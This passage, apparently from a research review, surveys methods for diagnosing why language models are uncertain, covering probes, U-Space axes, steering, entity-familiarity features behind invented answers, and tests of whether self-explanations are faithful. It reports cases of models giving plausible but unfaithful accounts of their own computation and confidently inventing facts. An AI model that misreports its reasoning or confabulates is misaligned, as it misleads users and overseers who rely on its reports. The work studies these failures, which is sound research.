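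For GPT-4o, most of the improvement disappeared. If GPT-4o had lacked only the named concept, a competent explanation of it should have helped about as much as a web page. The web passages may have contained other useful material, such as a worked solution to a similar problem, or o1-mini may have written poor explanations. Either way, the rise to 72.2% is a poor measure of how accurate the diagnoses were.

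The samples also appear to be small. GPT-4o's physics results are consistent with 16 and then 39 correct answers out of 54. One of the smaller improvements with web passages, from 52.2% to 56.5% for o1-mini in chemistry, would be consistent with one more correct answer, from 12 to 13 out of 23.

Nan and colleagues examined 40 of the questions by hand and found that the model still answered 23 of them wrongly after it received the passage. In one chemistry case, the named gap was "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions". The wrong answers confused moles with concentration and contained arithmetic errors, among other mistakes. The researchers conclude that the diagnosis was right but the model couldn't use the information. It is equally plausible that the diagnosis was incomplete because it missed unreliable calculation, a cause of the disagreement that no passage about acids would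 fix.

The matched triplets would allow a more direct test because each version has a known cause of uncertainty. Researchers could check whether the second model's label changes when the cause does, but they would first have to add a label for questions with several valid answers.

### Varying the wording, the model and the sampling

Taparia and colleagues use a different set of three causes: ambiguity, missing knowledge and the randomness of sampling. In an example of the third, Gemma 3 always named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in the *Addams Family* cartoons when it chose the most likely word at each step, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it sampled words at random. Astin is correct, so the remedy is to change the sampling settings.

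The method varies one thing at a time, collects five answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

- **Ambiguity:** the model answers five paraphrases of the question.
- **Missing knowledge:** five versions of the model answer the same question. Each version has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, which the researchers trained from a different random start.
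- **Sampling:** one version of the model answers the same question five times at random.

Taparia and colleagues point out that the three results are not shares of a total, because an ambiguous question can also make sampling more variable. They used AUROC to measure how well each result predicted wrong answers.

| Questions and model | Paraphrases | Adapters | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
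| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The measure of missing knowledge did no better than chance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions where missing knowledge should be a common reason for mistakes. The five adapters may have given the same answer to nearly every question, because they shared a base model and training data, and the researchers trained each for only one pass at a low learning rate. Young's warning about ensembles applies here, since agreement among the members hides the uncertainty that remains.

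The measure of ambiguity is misnamed, because it detects sensitivity to wording. A model can give different answers to paraphrases of a clear question, in which case asking the user to clarify would not necessarily help. The measure can also miss ambiguity, because a good paraphrase keeps any ambiguity in the original. Five ways of asking about the snake in *The Jungle Book* would all leave the film unspecified, and the model might answer for the same film every time.

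The measures are still useful as warnings on factual questions. On TriviaQA, 17% of answers were wrong when uncertainty was low for both paraphrases and sampling, and 83% were wrong when both were high. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, however, Gemma 3 tended to be more consistent when it was wrong than when it was right. Taparia and colleagues suggest a remedy for each cause, but they didn't test whether the remedies reduce the matching kind of uncertainty.

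### Tracing uncertainty to training examples

Saying that a model is missing knowledge doesn't identify the training that would have supplied it. In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhao and Huai (2026) try to find the relevant training examples, and the steps within them, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

One method collects a set of possible outputs, each consisting of reasoning and an answer. It uses examples with known answers to set thresholds for which outputs to include and when to stop sampling. With high probability over the choice of examples, these thresholds keep the rate at which sets lack a correct answer with valid reasoning within a chosen limit. Harder questions tend to need larger sets. With a limit of 40%, one model needed an average of 2.76 outputs per question on CLEVR-Math, a collection of maths problems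 about pictures.

The explanation concerns test questions for which the set leaves out the correct answer. For any group S of training examples, Li and colleagues define

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a model trained on } S \text{ produces a set with a correct, validly reasoned answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and use Shapley values to divide the credit among the examples. Exact values would again take too much computation, so the researchers sample random orders and estimate the effect of adding each example without fully retraining the model. They select the examples with the highest values and repeat the procedure for the individual reasoning steps in those examples.

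They then tested the selections by training on them. Across repeated trials with two models, the selected examples brought the correct answer into the set 83% and 100% of the time, and the selected steps did so 88% and 75% of the time. Randomly chosen examples and steps never did. This was an intervention with a control, which the test of missing concepts lacked.

Random examples are a weak control, though. The Shapley values already estimate whether training on an example would bring in the correct answer to that test question, so the selected examples should beat random ones almost by design. The experiment mainly confirms that the estimates were good enough. It also identifies training that would repair an answer, which may not be what made the model uncertain. A stronger control would be training examples that closely resemble the test question, because these might repair the answer just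 as often without any Shapley values.

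## What do a language model's internal states show about its doubt?

The proof by Tomov and colleagues applies to methods that use only a model's probabilities for its answers. A language model computes those probabilities in many steps, and the intermediate results could contain evidence about the cause of its doubt that is missing from the probabilities.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the list has 2,048 numbers. These numbers are like the coordinates of a point on a map, except that a map needs only two. A direction in this space is a fixed combination of the coordinates, as north-east is a combination of north and east. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) relies on the linear representation hypothesis,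 which holds that language models encode high-level features of a text approximately as such directions. To measure how far a state h points along a direction u, one multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), this gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

The simplest way to find a useful direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes probes that separate questions a model can answer from questions it can't, before the model produces any tokens. The AUROC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.890 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and the popularity of the question's subject at most 0.60. The test left out questions that a model only sometimes gets right, so these results are for the clearest cases.

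A probe may also be detecting features of the question rather than anything the model has worked out about it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that used only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty. Adding the hidden state improved accuracy in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly by at most about 3 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, on balanced samples from two other question sets, it improved accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

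Even a good probe of this kind has only two labels, known and unknown, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous question from contradictory evidence.

### Four axes made from words

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to identify what kind of doubt a model has. They start from two published word lists, one of 61 words that express uncertainty and one of 348 that express certainty, and use a separate language model to sort the words into four categories. They don't train on right and wrong answers.

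| Category | Some of its uncertainty words |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear, puzzling |
| Incompleteness | unknown, unexplained, mysterious |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconsistent, inconclusive |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, unreliable |

The next step is to find a direction for each word. This is easy at the last layer, where the model computes a score for every word directly from the hidden state. But Braun and colleagues use the state two-thirds of the way through the model, so they need to know how a change there would affect the scores after the remaining layers. The Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final state when one number of the earlier state changes slightly. The table differs from text to text, so the method uses an average over ordinary passages, J̄. If w_a is the direction for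 word a at the last layer, its direction at the earlier layer is

$$g_a = \bar J^{\top} w_a$$

Moving the hidden state along g_a makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word at this point or later in the text.

The method then averages the directions of the uncertainty words in each category and subtracts the average for the certainty words. The subtraction removes what the two groups share. Suppose one coordinate tracks formal writing and another tracks doubt, with "ambiguous" at (1, 1) and "unquestionably" at (1, −1). The difference is (0, 2), which leaves only the doubt. Finally, the method adjusts the four resulting axes to be at right angles to one another.

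Each token's hidden state now has four readings, one per axis. The method rescales them to a combined length of 1 and turns them into positive scores. If α̂_c is the rescaled reading for category c, then

$$s_c = \log\!\big(1 + e^{2\hat\alpha_c}\big), \qquad A = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c s_c^2}$$

The four scores indicate the kind of doubt at each token, and A measures the overall doubt. The formulas give the following results for three simple cases.

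| Direction of the hidden state | Ambiguity's share of the four scores | A |
|---|---|---|
| Toward ambiguity only | 51% | 2.44 |
| Equally toward all four kinds of doubt | 25% | 2.63 |
| Equally away from all four | 25% | 0.63 |

The shares are identical in the last two rows, although one state points to doubt of every kind and the other to certainty. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the shares don't show how much uncertainty there is. The rescaling also discards how strongly a state points along the axes, so a state that has almost nothing to do with doubt can get the same scores as one dominated by it.

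The method scores a whole answer by multiplying the value of A at the end of the model's written reasoning by the average entropy of the tokens in that reasoning.

### Does the score predict errors?

Braun and colleagues tested the score on the reasoning models Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small 1.1. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia, and it answered every question three times.

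Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Its median length was 1.3 to 4.8 times that for right answers, depending on the benchmark, so a method could do well just by tracking length. To control for this, the researchers divided the answers into ten groups by reasoning length and computed the AUROC within each group. The table gives averages over the models and benchmarks.

| Method | AUROC | AUROC among answers of similar length |
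|---|---|---|
| Combined U-Space score | 0.711 | 0.692 |
| The axes alone (A) | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| Average entropy alone | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| DeepConf (based on the 20 likeliest tokens at each step) | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Semantic entropy (ten extra answers) | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR (disagreement after random changes to the weights) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |

With length controlled, the combined score did best on every model, but it beat the best alternative by only about 3 points. It also needs no extra answers. Without the control, results were more mixed. On Magistral, counting tokens did better than the combined score (0.678 versus 0.657).

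Probes trained on right and wrong answers had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on, but fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 on the other benchmarks. The word-based axes don't have this problem because the method never fits them to a benchmark.

The axes also pick up more than hedging words in the reasoning. Counting the listed uncertainty words worked much worse. The combined score was also as accurate on the 77% of Gemma's answers whose reasoning contained none of those words as it was on the full set.

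All of this work concerns how likely an answer is to be wrong and does not test whether "ambiguity" or "conflicting evidence" correctly describes the doubt.

### Familiar names and made-up answers

The best evidence for a cause of doubt inside a language model comes from the narrower problem of questions about people and things the model may not have heard of. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for components of the hidden state that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One component responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent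 *20 Angry Men*.

To test the components, the researchers added the unknown-name direction to the hidden state of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model then refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and the change could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. For comparison, the researchers added ten random directions of the same kind. Editing the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The known-name direction had a smaller effect on refusals, but in one example adding it made the model invent details about a player called Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. Without the change, the model had declined to answer.

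Part of the mechanism is reduced attention to the name. Later parts of the model have to retrieve information stored there to recall a fact, and adding the unknown-name direction made them attend to it less, even when the name was known. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a naturally occurring mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku to the same kind of signal. They found that features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with users, and that features for familiar names and known answers switch them off. The model therefore answers a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds with an apology when the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

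When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The known-name features were suppressing the default refusal, although they were less active than for Jordan. They were responding to a familiar name even though the model had no correct answer to give. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused. It refused without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher, but boosting the known-name features made it invent a paper.

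This is a causal diagnosis of one particular error, and it passes the removal test. Conversely, adding the cause produces the same kind of error where there was none.

The diagnosis explains why the model answered instead of refusing, but not why it chose that paper over one of Karpathy's own, which is a separate foil in Miller's sense. It also covers only one case. The changes had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, and boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

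### What researchers have found since

The Karpathy mistake is a kind of error that is especially hard to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name. If this changed the answer's probabilities a lot, the error depended on something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the city often appears alongside his name. If the probabilities changed little, the model was more or less guessing, as when it names a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

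For Llama 3 8B, detection methods separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on a learned association. The hidden states for these errors look much like those for correct answers, because the model is recalling something in both cases. Training likewise taught the model to refuse 82% of the questions that led to guesses but only 33% of those that led to association errors. Even when a hidden state is good evidence that the model is drawing on what it knows about a subject, it can therefore be poor evidence that the answer is true.

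Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them. For ten models, they compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of an admission of ignorance. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, yet the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the model that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining mostly act near the end and are often too weak to reverse the result.

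This differs from the account of Claude, in which refusal is the default and recognition has to switch it off. Both accounts may be right, because the models and the questions are different, but it is too early to treat either as the general explanation of made-up answers.

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also show how hard it is to name a component correctly. Amplifying the parts that favour abstaining, by up to three times, reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%, which fits their name. Removing the parts that favour answering should then have produced more refusals, but 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts help the model to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so their name describes only some of what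 they do.

### What does steering prove?

Adding a direction to the hidden state to change a model's behaviour is called steering. Braun and colleagues used it to test whether their four axes have any causal role. For an axis u, they replaced the hidden state h with

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda \lVert h \rVert u$$

where λ sets the strength of the push as a fraction of the state's own size. They applied this across the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5 while it read a question, at strengths of 0.03 to 0.17. The model then hesitated over simple questions that it would normally answer with confidence. In another example, they pushed along the ambiguity axis for 50 tokens in the middle of the model's reasoning, and it lost confidence in that passage.

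These are individual examples from one model, without a count of how often the push worked or a comparison with random directions. A more serious problem is that the method builds each axis from directions that make words like "unclear" and "doubtful" more likely, so pushing along the axis should produce doubtful language almost by design.

Kazei's experiments show how much of a steering effect can be due to wording. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state along a direction linked to refusal made every targeted answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third became real refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced real refusals at the same rate. The opposite push turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the model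 opens its reply and not the knowledge behind it. This may be less true of other models. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the refusal openings became real refusals under a very strong push, and 30% to 40% did under a weaker one.

Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but a direction that makes the model hesitate when added may not be what makes it unsure of a particular question. The Karpathy case is stronger evidence because the researchers found the signal active during a natural mistake, and the mistake disappeared when they suppressed the signal. The equivalent test for U-Space would be to take a question with a high ambiguity reading, remove the ambiguity component from the hidden state, and check whether this lowers the model's uncertainty more than removing one of the other three components does.

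### Are the four labels right?

A high score on an axis made from words can also reflect the subject of the text rather than the model's doubt. Braun and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 whether Hamlet was left-handed. As the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies this, its tokens scored high for incompleteness. The play is incomplete on this point, but the model may have been quite sure of that. Ferrando and colleagues found a component with a similar ambiguity in an earlier Gemma model. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, and it was also active on news reports stating that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

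The opposite failure is possible too. The axes represent doubt in a form that the model could put into words, as Braun and colleagues intend, so they may miss causes of error that the model has no words for. A model that confuses two formulas without noticing has no reason to produce "contradictory" or "unclear". (Whether the reasons a model does give are truthful is a separate problem.)

The closest thing to a test of the labels uses matched prompts with a known source of doubt. Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs for each category. In one pair, the first prompt mentions a morning van and an evening van and then states how full "it" was, while the second replaces "it" with "the morning van". In another, two equally reliable documents give different bank balances in one prompt and the same balance in the other. For each category, the researchers averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's hidden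 state over the twelve pairs and looked up which words it most resembled. The words included "ambiguous" and "uncertainties" for ambiguity, "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence, and many Chinese phrases meaning "cannot" or "unable to" for missing information. Random directions yielded no interpretable words.

This test is a proper intervention on the source of doubt, and it suggests that the model represents the categories somewhat differently. But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflict overlapped a good deal, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. More importantly, the test didn't use the four axes. It shows that an average over twelve pairs resembles sensible words, but not that the highest of the four readings identifies the source of doubt in any one prompt.

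The paper gives one worked example per category for the axes themselves, but no accuracy figure. The example for general uncertainty is a request for the area of an impossible triangle, with sides 3, 4 and 8. The right response is to point out the false premise, but the label "general uncertainty" wouldn't lead anyone to do that.

Braun and colleagues ran this kind of test for emotions but not for doubt. They built axes in the same way from words for anger, sadness and fear, then applied them to online comments that people had already labelled. Among 1,262 negative comments, each axis separated its own emotion from the rest with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76. Doubt could be tested similarly with their existing matched prompts or with the question triplets of Goloburda and colleagues. The triplets would be the harder test because none of the four axes represents a question with several valid answers,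 so a model asked to name a desert animal, for example, should score low on all of them.

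## Can a model say truthfully why it is unsure?

Most people can't inspect a language model's hidden states, but they can ask it why it is unsure. It will usually give a sensible reason, but it is hard to tell whether that reason is correct.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which seem coherent and understandable to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a simple example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

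A language model learns to write explanations largely from text by people, so it learns which reasons people tend to give. If someone asks why it is uncertain about a claim about vitamin D, it can reply that the studies disagree, because people often write this about such claims. It might give the same reason even if an odd word in the question had caused the uncertainty.

Checking a model's stated reason requires changing something, such as the input, and seeing whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes removing the words that a model lists as important for its answer. If the explanation is faithful, the model should no longer be able to reach that answer. When three models judged whether a text was positive or negative, the most faithful type of explanation was different for each model. The paper concludes that people should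 not trust such explanations in general.

### Explaining doubt by conflicting evidence

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) try to make explanations of uncertainty more faithful by first looking inside the model to find the relevant parts of the text. Their method, CLUE, checks a claim against two or three pieces of evidence. It is unrelated to Antorán and colleagues' method of the same name, which produces counterfactual explanations of uncertainty.

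Suppose the claim is that vitamin D prevents colds. The first piece of evidence is a trial which found that people who took vitamin D had fewer colds. The second is a larger trial that found no difference. CLUE starts with the model's probabilities for three verdicts. If these are 0.45 for "supports", 0.45 for "refutes" and 0.10 for "neutral", the entropy is 1.37 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58.

The next step is to find phrases that the model links to each other. Language models use attention to draw on some tokens while processing others, and each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel. CLUE takes the head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict. If A_pq is the attention from token p to token q, the strength of the link between them is

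$$a_{pq} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{pq} + A_{qp})$$

An algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens within a group form a phrase. For the vitamin D claim, it might link "prevents colds" to "fewer colds" in the first trial, and "fewer colds" to "no difference" in the second. Another model, GPT-4o, then labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

Finally, the original model receives the three strongest pairs with their labels, gives its verdict, and explains how each pair affected its confidence. It might write that the first trial agrees with the claim, but that the conflict with the larger trial lowers its confidence.

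A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while it writes. Sun and colleagues switched off each attention head in turn on 300 examples and selected the 100 whose removal changed the entropy most. In these heads, they multiply the attention to everything outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If 20% of a head's attention went to the phrases before, the share rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 96%.

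One weakness of CLUE is that it picks phrases using the attention head that matters most to the verdict, and a different head may matter more to the uncertainty. Its explanations are also limited to agreement and conflict in the text, so if the model were unsure because it had learned too little about clinical trials, CLUE would still produce an explanation about the two trials.

Mistakes in the early steps can also carry over into the explanations. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those appeared in the explanations.

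### Do the explanations mention the words that matter?

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the text, so that the larger trial might have "quietly" found no difference. They measure how much the entropy changes and check whether the new explanation includes the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention words that changed the entropy a lot more often than words that hardly changed it. They made 12 altered versions of each of 600 examples from each dataset, and computed the correlation

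$$r = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{not mentioned}}}{s}\,\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average size of the entropy change, s is the standard deviation of those changes, and m is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A score of zero means that whether an explanation mentions a word is unrelated to the word's effect.

For comparison, the researchers asked each model to find the most influential pairs of phrases itself and explain its uncertainty. HealthVer contains health claims, and DRUID is closer to everyday fact-checking.

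| Dataset and model | Simply asked | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

When simply asked, all three models mentioned influential words less often than other words. CLUE with steering scored above zero in every case, but the scores were small. For example, if half of the inserted words were influential and the explanations mentioned half of all the words, a score of 0.10 would mean they mentioned 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others.

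Four of the six scores with steering are statistically significant at the 1% level. But the test treats the 12 versions of each example as independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the 1% level suggests.

The negative scores also depend on the setting. With three pieces of evidence instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 on HealthVer when simply asked. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 0.12 with two pieces, higher than any score in the table. CLUE with steering still scored higher in both settings, at 0.13 and 0.18. The choice of model may matter as much as the method, although both results come from one dataset.

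The test is also indirect. An explanation passes if it contains the inserted word, even if that word made the model less certain and the explanation gives it as a reason for confidence. Random adjectives are also not the kind of cause CLUE's explanations describe. A more direct test would replace the larger trial with one that agrees with the first. The entropy should then fall, and the explanation should no longer mention a conflict. If the entropy stayed at 1.37 bits, the conflict would not have been the reason for the model's doubt.

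### Which explanations did people prefer?

Sun and colleagues asked 12 people to rank explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from simply asking Qwen and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would give 67% because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. On the other four criteria, such as helpfulness and consistency, a CLUE explanation came first 72% to 76% of the time. The raters hardly agreed about overall quality, with agreement coefficients of 0.002 to 0.158 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

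The steered version was more faithful, but its average rank for overall quality was slightly worse (1.925, against 1.908 for the other version, where 1 is best). Sun and colleagues see this as a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Such a trade-off may exist, but the gap is only two places in total over 120 rankings, and the steered version ranked better on three of the other four criteria. Rankings also can't show whether an explanation helps people judge a claim. Testing that requires an experiment in which people use the explanations.

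### Training a model to give reasons

Unlike CLUE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give a confidence score and a reason for its doubt along with each answer. The researchers ask the model each of 90,000 questions 100 times and group similar responses. GPT-4 compares one response from each group and summarises, in the first person, why the model is uncertain. The confidence score depends on how many responses are in the group with the correct answer, so 30 out of 100 gives a score of 3 out of 10. The researchers then train the model to produce the answer, the reason and the score in a single response.

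In one example, the question depended on the location of the Howard Centre. The trained model's reason for being unsure was that the centre was probably in Letchworth, founded in 1903, but could be in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. This explanation is much more useful than a score alone, because a reader knows what to look up.

A second stage of training uses rewards to improve the confidence scores. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

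$$R = 1 - 2(y - c)^2$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.82, whether the model's stated reason for being unsure is accurate or invented. This stage therefore gives the model no direct incentive to keep its reasons faithful.

Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge whether the reasons matched the variation in the model's answers. On questions like those used in training, SaySelf scored 8.3 out of 10, while other methods scored between 5.1 and 6.7. It also had the highest score on four of the five other datasets. The exception was a set of true-or-false questions, where it scored 5.5 and the best method scored 8.1. GPT-4's ratings agreed closely with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

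Leaving the reasons out of the training made the confidence scores less accurate on all six datasets. On HaluEval, a test of made-up answers, the average gap between confidence and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.43. The reasons therefore seem to carry some information about how far to trust an answer. But the reasons used in training are GPT-4's account of the model's behaviour, much like the diagnoses by a second model that Nan and colleagues tested. The model learns to imitate an outside observer, and may do so without any access to its own uncertainty.

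### Can a model report its own range of answers?

A model can hardly explain why it is unsure between two answers if it can't report which answers it might give. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests this more basic ability. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might answer "Paris" most of the time, but sometimes "Toulouse" or "Marseille". A faithful summary of its answers should include all three and show that Paris is by far the most likely.

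Their measure works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The researchers sample 50 answers from the model, then hide one word in another answer, such as "Barton" in a sentence about Australia's first prime minister. A second model fills in the blank twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If it gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 with the summary and 0.78 with the answers, the summary has kept most of the information. The final score averages these differences over many words and questions.

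The measure detects fairly subtle faults. Kirchhof and colleagues compared good summaries with versions that were accurate but left out some possibilities or details. Their measure rated the good summary as better 93% of the time, while a language model given a prompt modelled on SaySelf's did so only 47% of the time. That model was much smaller than GPT-4, but the result still raises doubts about SaySelf's high ratings, because a model used this way may miss what a reason leaves out.

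The researchers then tested 20 models. The table shows four of them, with scores multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Model | Most likely answer only | Asked to summarise all options | Reasoned about options first | Shown 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

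Asking a model to summarise its own possible answers was usually no better than taking its single most likely answer, and never improved the score by more than 2 points. Models did much better when the researchers showed them a sample of their own answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B, summaries of such samples scored 90 when people wrote them and 88 when the model did. The models can evidently write a good summary, but they lack information about their own answers until they are given samples, which any other reader could use in the same way.

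Without the samples, Qwen 2.5 72B tended to list several options regardless of how uncertain it was. It did so for 85% of the questions on which its answers varied and 67% of those on which they all agreed. The extra options were sometimes useful, since 74% of these summaries included the correct answer, while the single answer was correct 71% of the time. The extra options were plausible, but often the model was unlikely to give them as its answer.

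Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries, which improved its score on the training questions but not on new ones, even from the same dataset. SaySelf used nine times as many questions and a different measure, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Applying the fill-in-the-blank measure to SaySelf's reasons would be informative. Kirchhof and colleagues also tested only open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

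### How consistent are words of doubt?

People often express doubt with a word such as "perhaps" rather than a full explanation. A model may use such words differently from people, but they could still be informative if it used each one consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 datasets.

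The test measures a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and computing the share that don't contradict it. The value of a word is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "probably" occurs in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8. The test is generous because each model in effect sets its own meaning for each word.

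Within a single task, the words were fairly reliable. For GPT-5, a word's value differed from the confidence in a new sentence by 0.11 on average. The average difference rose to 0.26 when the value came from one task and the sentence from another. It rose for every model, though only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The words also had similar values, even though confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the values within a task was only 8% of their average. This makes its small errors across tasks less impressive, because words that all mean nearly the same thing can't shift much.

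The ranking of the words was more stable across tasks. For most models, the rank correlation between tasks was at least 0.68, but much of this came from sentences with no word of doubt, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a separate category. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. So for many models, whether a sentence expresses any doubt is informative, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" often means little.

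Liu and Cohan also told four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. This made the values of the words even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% to 13% of the average.

### Do models have access to their own states?

The probes in the previous section show that hidden states can contain information about whether a model knows an answer. The evidence is mixed on whether the model can use that information when it describes its own uncertainty.

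*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models are better than other models at communicating how sure they are. Without written reasoning, the confidence that DeepSeek R1 32B states has little to do with whether its answers are right. In other tests, however, reasoning models became more overconfident the longer they reasoned, especially on questions they got wrong.

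Even when reasoning helps, introspection may not be the reason. Written reasoning often lists several candidate answers, and the model can base its confidence on that text, much as the models in the SelfReflect study could summarise their own answers when given them to read. One way to check is to give the same reasoning to a different model. If the second model estimates the first one's confidence equally well, the first has shown no special access to its own states.

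*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how sure a model's statement sounds to a reader with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure, which the paper describes as only weak alignment between their words and their confidence.

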